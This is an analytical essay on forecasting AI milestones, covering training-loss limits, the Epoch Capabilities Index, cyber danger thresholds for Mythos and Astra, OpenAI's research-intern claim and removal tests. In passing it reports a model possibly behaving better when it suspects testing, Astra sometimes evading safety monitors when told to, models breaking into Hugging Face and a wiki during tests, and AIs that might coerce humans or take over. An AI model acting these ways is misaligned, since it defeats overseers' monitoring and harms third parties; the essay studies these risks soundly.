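Kaplan's evidence that stronger base models are safer comes from an automated check for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Among four recent Claude models, scores fell as the size of the base model increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for the test. The comparison gives some reason to think that a stronger base model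 isn't more dangerous, but it hardly shows that a weaker one with more reinforcement learning would be more dangerous, because it doesn't isolate the amount of reinforcement learning.

Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. The reply is that the models doing the monitoring will improve too. That prediction may be right, but Pachocki proposed the limit because he doubts that monitoring will keep up.

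### One scale from forty tests

Kaplan would rather judge models by what they can do after all their training, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any single test eventually saturates and can't separate very weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index's method, which addresses this by combining about 40 tests into one scale covering around 200 models.

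They assume that each model has a capability *C*, and that each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the expected score on a test is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 95%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

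Readers can therefore convert an index score into expected results on particular tests, which they can't do with a loss of 0.70. The index also reflects gains from reinforcement learning, and it can remain useful after any one test becomes too easy if people keep adding harder ones. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

But the index uses one number to describe a model, and AI's abilities are uneven, so two models that score 150 may be good at quite different things. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index also has most of the limitations of the tests it combines. A score of 170 is therefore a poor substitute for a milestone that names an ability, such as finding a flaw in a hospital's software or completing a week-long project.

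The index could still be a milestone for general progress if the question fixed enough details, starting with whose version counts. Anthropic's version combines internal and external tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so outsiders can't fully reproduce it. o3 would have met a milestone of 148 on Anthropic's version but not on Epoch's. Anthropic also ran its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings, which makes close comparisons between the companies unreliable.

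Uncertainty in the scores can also make it unclear whether a milestone has been met. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from about 152 to 158, so nobody could have said with confidence whether it had reached 155. As with time horizons, the date a milestone is met also depends on whether unreleased models count. On Anthropic's version, an internal model reached 181.8 in September 2026, while the company's best released model in early December was at 179.4, so the company had met a milestone of 180 internally but not yet with a released model.

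### Loss as a warning, capability as a limit

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements, such as an index of capability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people still are. Outside evaluators would test internal models with roughly the same access as an employee, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. Companies would also wait before using a new model to develop the next one. Portfolio reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for substantially more capable models.

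*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) considers instead a limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Two of its requirements are useful for judging any limit. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how the rule applies, and the rule should still slow progress when companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid it.

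A limit on training loss can be applied very precisely once everyone uses the same text and tokenizer, but it is easy to evade. A limit on an index score is harder to apply exactly, but also harder to evade without selling a worse product. Kaplan therefore has the better case about what should set the limit, while Pachocki is more convincing about timing, because a company can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins but can get an index score only after it has built the model.

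A company also can't simply convert between training loss and capability. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the Epoch index. A loss limit of 0.70 might correspond to a modest or a very large gain in capability.

Forecasters have less reason to worry about gaming, at least for now. OpenAI gains nothing by reporting a high loss, so gaming would do little to distort a question about whether it will report a base model with a loss of 0.70 or lower on the same code by the end of 2027, provided it keeps publishing. If the industry adopted 0.70 as a limit, companies would have a reason to stop at 0.71, and the answer would depend on the limit as much as on progress in AI.

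## Capabilities that alarm: warning signs and danger thresholds

Pachocki's limits would depend on companies agreeing in advance on what should make them stop. Without such an agreement, people have to notice a danger as it develops and decide together to act. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this would not happen with AGI, because no event would serve as a fire alarm.

The argument starts from a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

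Each student checked whether the others looked worried and saw people trying to look calm. Yudkowsky notes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people who would ignore the smoke will leave when the alarm rings. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

The rest of the argument can be set out in four steps:

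1. People who face an ambiguous danger often need a shared signal, more than they need further evidence, before they will act.
2. No achievement short of AGI will be that signal, because people can always reply that the task was easier than it looked. Many did so when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.
3. Experts won't supply the signal either. Most of them don't know what the leading team knows, and even the leading team can be badly wrong. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew.
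4. Anyone who waits for an agreed sign before preparing will therefore wait until it is too late.

The second step has held up well. AI has since won gold at the olympiad and solved well-known open problems in mathematics, and people still disagree about whether AGI is here, close or a decade away. Christiano said beforehand how much a gold medal would change his forecast, but that didn't commit anyone else to changing theirs.

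The third has only partly held up. Outsiders still know much less than the leading companies do. But Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles against worrying until the very end, and some have done the opposite. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace and wants companies' safety rules to become mandatory. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has publicly warned of significant harm if AI escapes human control. People in charge can now say such things without embarrassment, even though no agreed sign ever came.

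In 2026 companies and governments acted on narrower signs, such as a model's ability to break into computers, without first agreeing on how near AGI was. This weakens the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, though he could fairly answer that they acted late and did too little.

The comparison with fire alarms also leaves out drills. People leave a building when the bell rings partly because schools have drilled them to do it since childhood. If drills can teach people to respond to an arbitrary noise, companies might be able to use them to teach a response to a warning sign that people would otherwise argue about.

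### Agreeing on the signs beforehand

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, and he describes them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if an AI model has capability X, called a tripwire capability, the developer will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay releasing or even developing the model until those safeguards are in place.

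People can support a commitment to adopt safeguards once AI reaches capability X without agreeing on when that will happen. Someone who expects X next year will expect the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks X will never arrive will expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

By the end of 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would. None of the three had explained how it chose its thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested five criteria for a good one:

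- An AI with the ability would plausibly threaten society at large if its developer released it widely without safeguards.
- The safeguards are hard to build. If they were cheap, companies could simply adopt them now.
- Without them, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough for someone to design a test from it.
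- The ability might arrive fairly soon.

Karnofsky then proposed six tripwires and sketched a demanding test for each:

| Tripwire: AI that can... | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Guide a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the AI |
| Raise a mid-level state weapons programme to the standard of the best experts of 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need a top expert |
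| Raise a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the top intelligence services | Professional hackers use the AI to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Flaw-hunters get early access, and testers see whether they find many more |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper | Experts design an AI campaign, and a randomised trial measures the cost of each changed vote |
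| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | The AI attempts real research tasks, and its developer watches for faster progress |

Karnofsky uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests that someone could in principle run within a year or so. Most of the tests companies were using in 2024 were much easier, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably nowhere near the tripwire, but passing one is little evidence that the model has reached it. A model that passes a limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as though the model has the dangerous ability.

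Karnofsky describes these ideas as a sketch, and acknowledges a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage to Anthropic's president. The criteria and tripwires refer to damage, not economic growth. An AI could cause $100 billion of damage without changing the growth rate of a world economy that produces more than $100 trillion a year.

### Actor, uplift and harm

A danger threshold has to specify who is using the AI, how much the AI helps them, and what they could then do. Karnofsky's biological example specifies all three. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The AI gives advice as good as a human expert's, enough to give the actor a better than 10% chance of releasing a weapon that could be catastrophically damaging. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

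The companies' early thresholds were vaguer. Google's referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert" and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". Howard's clairvoyant could observe every laboratory in the world and still be unable to tell whether assistance had improved enough to count as meaningful.

A numerical threshold can be tested, but the test needs enough participants and a control group. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate, and 30 volunteers attempt a harmless equivalent of the task with the AI's help. If the true chance of success were 10%, all of them would fail only about 4% of the time, so if they did all fail, the developer could be fairly confident that the model was below the threshold. With ten volunteers, all would fail 35% of the time, so the same result would be weak evidence. The developer also needs a second group working without the AI. If 11% succeed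 with it and 9% without it, the model has added almost nothing, even though the success rate is above 10%.

The threshold also depends on conditions outside the model. Karnofsky points out that tight enough controls on materials, such as made-to-order DNA, could stop a novice who had excellent advice. The same model could therefore be above the threshold one year and below it the next. That is reasonable for a safety rule, which should respond to the actual danger, but awkward for a forecaster who wants to predict when AI will gain a particular ability.

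Testers can also miss an ability if they elicit it poorly. The usual remedy is a buffer, which means the developer acts when tests suggest the tripwire is close, without waiting for proof. A company may therefore act well before any model has the ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The danger thresholds for cyber capabilities were the first to get a serious public test. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had abilities that could reshape cybersecurity. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations first, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

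Anthropic had judged its own model, Mythos, although its partners could then see for themselves what it did. Anthropic later added more partners, and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate reflects how much the software matters and doesn't measure how well Mythos can attack it.

Security teams worried about hacking by Mythos, while people on Twitter panicked about the model's time horizon. An observer who asked only whether Mythos had caused alarm would not have distinguished the two concerns.

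The restrictions on this level of ability did not last long. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) appeared on May 29, less than two months after the announcement, and also reported that Anthropic was close to raising money at a valuation of more than $900 billion. The alarm may have helped raise that valuation by advertising the model, but the report also mentions strong demand for Anthropic's coding tools, which is a simpler explanation. These figures don't show a separate economic effect of Mythos's hacking ability.

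Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos to find an attack on HAWK, a new method for signing digital documents, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK result is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Someone judging whether a milestone had been met could check a result like this in an afternoon. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed, and checking it takes expertise.

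### Astra and the "critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out in advance what would count as a critical level of hacking ability. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

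No human actor appears in this wording, because the model does the work itself. It names no amount of damage either.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. These precautions are an example of a buffer because OpenAI took them before it was sure Astra had reached the threshold.

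Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's newest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The threshold doesn't account for all of this. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra wasn't involved. The two-week pause came directly after that break-in, so it was partly a response to an actual incident, whereas a tripwire is meant to prompt action before one happens.

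On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

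This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against only a few. It may have had more evidence than it published. Still, two careful resolvers could have read the post and disagreed about whether the written criteria had been met, so OpenAI's decision rested partly on its own judgement.

OpenAI also had incentives both for and against rating a model as critical, because the rating delays the model's release but also advertises how powerful it is. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe.

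A forecaster can't assume that a model with the highest danger rating will be withheld. Under the rules that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI scored a model's risk after safeguards and could release it only if the score was medium or lower. In 2026 OpenAI rated Astra's ability as critical, the highest rating, judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Only selected users got its most advanced hacking abilities.

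Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate monitoring software to catch much of the rest, but found that Astra could sometimes evade that kind of monitoring when testers told it to try.

The visible economic effects were burdens that fell mostly on OpenAI. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Customers were slightly affected too, because the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains. These effects matter to a company competing with rivals, but they are tiny on the scale of an economy.

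### The weakness that nobody would name

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It called the threat to sensitive information significant. The same day, it and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security researcher, Steve Povolny, who thinks the statements concern different questions. Spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption, so a secret that must last twenty years may be in danger even if no one can read it yet.

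Eight large technology companies then jointly urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had independently found encryption weaknesses, but they did not name any algorithm. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, they also withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027.

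Outsiders therefore had to rely on the few people who had seen the evidence. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that one of them, the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid". That is much better than a company's word alone, but the public could not check this finding for themselves, as anyone could with the HAWK attack.

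Some of the alarm may also have been about the wrong discovery. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the newer, post-quantum methods, and many news reports described it alongside the NSA's warning. The companies later said the two were unrelated. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky explains that even a quantum computer performing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall well short of what the attack needs.

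The clearest financial reaction was in bitcoin, which depends on one of the older methods. The Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026) reports that it fell about 18%, from above $59,000 on Wednesday to $48,260 on Friday. But bitcoin had been at roughly $97,000 earlier in the year, and more than three quarters of the fall from that level came before the warning. Mint's *AI breakthrough rattles Bitcoin* (2026) adds that investors had withdrawn $6.2 billion from US bitcoin funds in November and that high bond yields were also pushing the price down.

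Elsewhere, money moved between companies more than it disappeared. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reports that shares in Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fell 9.8% in a day, while shares in Cloudflare, which sells internet security, rose 12.5%. European share indices hardly changed. The larger economic effect will probably be the cost of replacing old cryptography, which organisations already had to do because of quantum computers but may now do sooner.

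This episode is the closest thing in 2026 to Yudkowsky's fire alarm. The NSA gave the public almost no evidence, yet its warning led fierce competitors to issue a joint statement within about a day. Researchers had known since 1994 that a quantum computer could break these codes, but most organisations responded slowly to that evidence, even though it was much better. An official warning that everyone heard at once seems to have prompted quick action where years of published mathematics had not, which supports the first step of Yudkowsky's argument.

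The warning did not persuade everyone to act immediately. Britain kept its 2031 target for its most important systems, and Burnham told people to be concerned but "not be alarmed". Mario Gongora, a researcher whose colleague develops new encryption, writes in *Digital security* that organisations accept the threat and agree that they must act, but then ask whether they could wait a few more years. Yudkowsky expected people to respond to signs of AGI in much the same way.

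### Forecasting the alarm itself

"AI becomes alarmingly good at hacking" would be a poor milestone because its date would depend on the observer. In the first week of December, the head of Cloudflare declared, "This is no longer a drill", some bitcoin owners sold, and Britain's prime minister asked for calm. They were all responding to the same discovery, though most of them didn't know what it was.

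The amount of alarm would also depend on novelty. Astra made news as the first model that OpenAI rated as critical. The tenth such model may get only a line in a technical document, even if it is far better at breaking into computers. Someone who used alarm to track AI's hacking ability could conclude that the ability had peaked in 2026.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to dating alarming capabilities. The public learned of the cryptographic weaknesses in December, but the companies found them earlier, at a time they have not disclosed. Kahn mentions evidence that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page and that the company failed to disclose it. Outsiders could not be alarmed by that until the evidence came out, so a record of alarms largely shows when information became public.

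Alarm is worth forecasting even when the ability behind it turns out to be harmless, because frightened people pass laws, pause training runs and sell assets. A forecaster can make such a question checkable by naming who must react and what they must do. "Will governments be alarmed by AI codebreaking in 2027?" fails the clarity test because it specifies neither. Published documents could settle this version: "Before January 1, 2028, will Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publish a target earlier than 2031 for moving its highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography?"

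A forecaster could ask when an AI will first break a named cipher at a stated key length on ordinary computers, alongside the question of whether the agency will change its 2031 target. An AI might break the cipher before the agency acts, perhaps in secret, or the agency might move its target because of a weakness that never leads to a practical attack. If forecasters expect the cipher to be broken in 2029 and the target to stay at 2031, then by their estimate the government's schedule is at least two years too slow, and officials could learn this before the cipher is broken.

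## Automated AI research: a company's own milestone and the removal test

One of Karnofsky's six tripwires is AI that automates AI research or greatly speeds it up. This tripwire is more directly tied to impact than the other five, because a company with such an AI could reach every later capability sooner. To identify when such an AI arrives, a company can describe research tasks it should be able to do, as OpenAI did with its "automated research intern". A forecaster can instead use a removal test, which defines a milestone by how much a field's output would fall if all the humans left. Ajeya Cotra has proposed several such tests.

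### An intern with a deadline

On an OpenAI livestream in October 2025, someone asked Sam Altman when AGI would arrive. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying the term had become "hugely overloaded". He said OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, then a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means".

Altman didn't define the intern either, and its description changed over the following year. On the livestream, he called "an intern-level AI research assistant" plausible by that September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a post the next day, he described it as an internal goal, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and added that OpenAI might "totally fail" (*Bluesky Thread*, 2025). Neither statement specified a task, a success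 rate or who would judge the result. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern for tasks that would take a person a few days.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

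The September definition's time span of a few days had been public since March. But "well-defined" and "under human direction" weren't in OpenAI's earlier statements, and both make the goal easier. The definition also dropped the word "autonomous" and the mention of GPUs. OpenAI can fairly reply that human interns also get well-defined tasks and plenty of direction, and that its chief scientist spoke in October 2025 of AI research at the level of an intern, according to The Information. Still, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI could have prevented much of that objection by publishing its September definition in October 2025.

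### What OpenAI counted

Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time humans worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

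These are measures of input. An agent that runs for eight hours adds one agent-workday whether it succeeds or fails. Kahn nevertheless described the 3.1 agent-workdays as days of "research output". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* better interprets the number as how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. As a measure of work done, the number could be too low, because agents are often several times faster than people, or too high, because they also waste a lot of effort.

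OpenAI also reports that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had grown a great deal too. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is smaller but more persuasive, because researchers can spend a lot on AI without getting much done, but have little reason to stop asking for help unless they are getting it elsewhere.

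OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest, because the tasks that agents can't do will become the bottleneck. Suppose agents instantly did the work that used to take 90% of a project's time, and people did the rest at their old pace. The project would go ten times faster, and making the agents better at their part couldn't speed it up further.

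### Tasks of "a few days"

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks and how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on more complex tasks. In the six months before the September announcement, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

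Eight hours is one working day, so those results don't show that agents can do tasks that take a few days. They don't refute OpenAI's claim either, because the definition requires only that a system can do such tasks. It sets no minimum success rate and allows a human to direct the work.

On that lenient reading the claim is almost certainly true, and was probably true months earlier. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, spring 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes automating parts of straightforward safety projects that might take a person between a day and a few weeks. On two large, easy-to-check software projects, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. A lenient judge could have ruled that the intern milestone was met that spring, while a strict one might rule that it still hasn't been.

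"Well-defined" is the most important qualifier here. Greenblatt estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, he thinks it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. An AI with a horizon of only three hours on typical company work might therefore have a horizon of three or four weeks on the easily checked tasks.

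The amount of direction matters as well. If a researcher corrects an agent every hour, a three-day task has in effect become two dozen one-hour tasks. An outside resolver would need:

- a random sample of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, including those with unclear outcomes, which OpenAI left out
- an estimate, made before the agent started, of how long each task would take a skilled person
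- a record of how often people stepped in and how much of their time it took
- graders with no stake in the result
- a required success rate, chosen in advance.

OpenAI presumably has much of this in its logs already. It deserves some credit for publicly naming a date and then publishing figures that weaken its own case. But it has not published a test for its March 2028 automated researcher, and outsiders could write one now. Another Redwood Research post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, turned Anthropic's loosely worded prediction of "powerful AI" into one that events could prove false, and gave it about a 6% chance.

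### What would happen if the humans left

Cotra begins with farming. Tractors and harvesters add enormously to what farmers grow, but if all the people stopped work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. The same is true of every other major sector and always has been. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three points at which that would change:

- **Adequacy:** the machines can produce something on their own, however slowly.
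- **Parity:** losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** the field would produce more without the humans. Chess is already like this, because a person who helps a chess program only gets in its way.

Cotra applies each of these to AI research and to AI production, which makes six milestones. Production covers chips, chip factories, the machines inside them, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as AI learned to run mines and factories. According to Redwood Research, her median dates for parity are early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production.

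An example of an imaginary AI company, with invented figures, shows how the milestones differ. The company's people always produce 50 units of research progress per month when they work without AI.

| Stage | People and AIs together | People alone | AIs alone | Loss without AIs | Loss without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Adequacy | 150 | 50 | 3 | 67% | 98% |
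| Parity | 400 | 50 | 60 | 88% | 85% |
| Slowdown of 25% | 1,000 | 50 | 750 | 95% | 25% |
| Supremacy | 2,000 | 50 | 2,100 | 98% | a gain of 5% |

The two losses in the top row add up to 150%. People alone produce 50 of the 100 units, and the other 50 exist only when people and AIs work together. Those 50 disappear whichever side leaves, so they count in both losses. If *B* is the output of both together, *H* that of the humans alone and *A* that of the AIs alone, the losses sum to:

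$$\frac{B-H}{B} + \frac{B-A}{B} = 2 - \frac{H+A}{B}$$

This equals 100% only when *H* and *A* add up to *B*, which would mean that neither side makes the other more productive.

The row for a 25% slowdown uses Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation" of AI research. Under that definition, AI has fully automated the research if whichever company leads at the time could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the number arbitrary.

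Parity is a much lower bar in this example because it requires only that *A* exceed *H*. When the company reaches it, losing its people would still cut its output by 85%. To then meet the 25% definition, the AIs' output on their own has to grow more than twelvefold. Yet in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra guesses that the two would happen at about the same time. Greenblatt similarly gives a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028 and 26% for a stricter version in which firing everyone slows progress by only about 5%. Both forecasts make sense if AI research speeds up sharply around parity. If it doesn't, the milestones could be years apart, and the choice of percentage would matter a great deal.

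### A test that nobody will run

Howard's clairvoyant couldn't date any of this, because no company is going to fire all its researchers as a test. Cotra likewise says that adequacy may pass unnoticed, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could only just manage it. She thinks that today's agents would get stuck if left alone, and that progress would stop within weeks. But tens of thousands of them writing terrible code for years might advance the field a little, and she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy.

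To judge parity, the resolver also has to decide what counts as removing the AIs. Greenblatt compares firing the humans with going back to the AI of 2020, so old tools such as basic autocomplete may stay. In Cotra's August version, the company gives up its AI agents.

Neither version sets how much time people get to adjust. If agents have written most of a company's code and nobody has read it, people who suddenly lost the agents might do worse for several months than they did in 2020. The company could then reach parity partly because its people had become less able to work without the agents, even if its AIs hadn't improved. A resolver who looked at the second year after the removal might give a different answer from one who looked at the first month.

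### AI that could outlive people

Under one of Cotra's removal tests, an AI population is self-sufficient if every human could drop dead and the AIs would "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The AIs would need robots to repair power lines, mine quartz for silicon and build new chip factories. Self-sufficiency in this sense is close to adequacy in AI production.

Cotra chose this milestone because it relates to AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon shut down too. The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability, since AIs that could run a power plant don't count if nobody has given them the robots to do it. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can. If someone doubts that, the question would reveal a real disagreement with her about the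 future. She does expect a period, though, in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last few workers are.

In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

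Their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, is largely about robots. Lee remembers visiting a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later they hadn't, although they needed no obvious breakthrough. Humanoid robots would also need much better hands and would have to work for years without expensive repairs. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their brains, which AI companies are improving quickly.

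Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, or that AI will learn well enough to work it out by trial and error.

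The delivery robots are a weak comparison, because Lee says they weren't very profitable, and the demand for AI chips is enormous. His stronger argument is that companies will usually find it cheaper to automate 95–99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Self-sufficiency requires machines to do that last part too, in every mine and power station that AI depends on.

Another measure from the debate, the number of people AI still needs, is more useful than the milestone itself. Cotra guesses it is now in the tens of millions, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it shrinks. She can imagine it falling to thousands well before it reaches zero, while Lee thinks a modern economy would need far more people than that. Estimates would be rough, but researchers could make them every year without removing anybody. They would also give an earlier warning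 than the milestone, since an AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to bribe or coerce them.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, applies a removal test to a narrower field, coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In Cotra's terms, this is parity for coding.

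The group first forecast the date from METR's time horizons. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

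Lifland's requirement was 125 years. In a comment under the update on the AI Futures Project site, he calculated that using it would move Kokotajlo's date by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, which would take about 31 months at the assumed 4.5 months each. The delay is shorter because the doublings speed up in the model. The date therefore depends on a required horizon that nobody can look up and an acceleration that people dispute.

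In its August update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It now gives most weight to "coding uplift", the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then:

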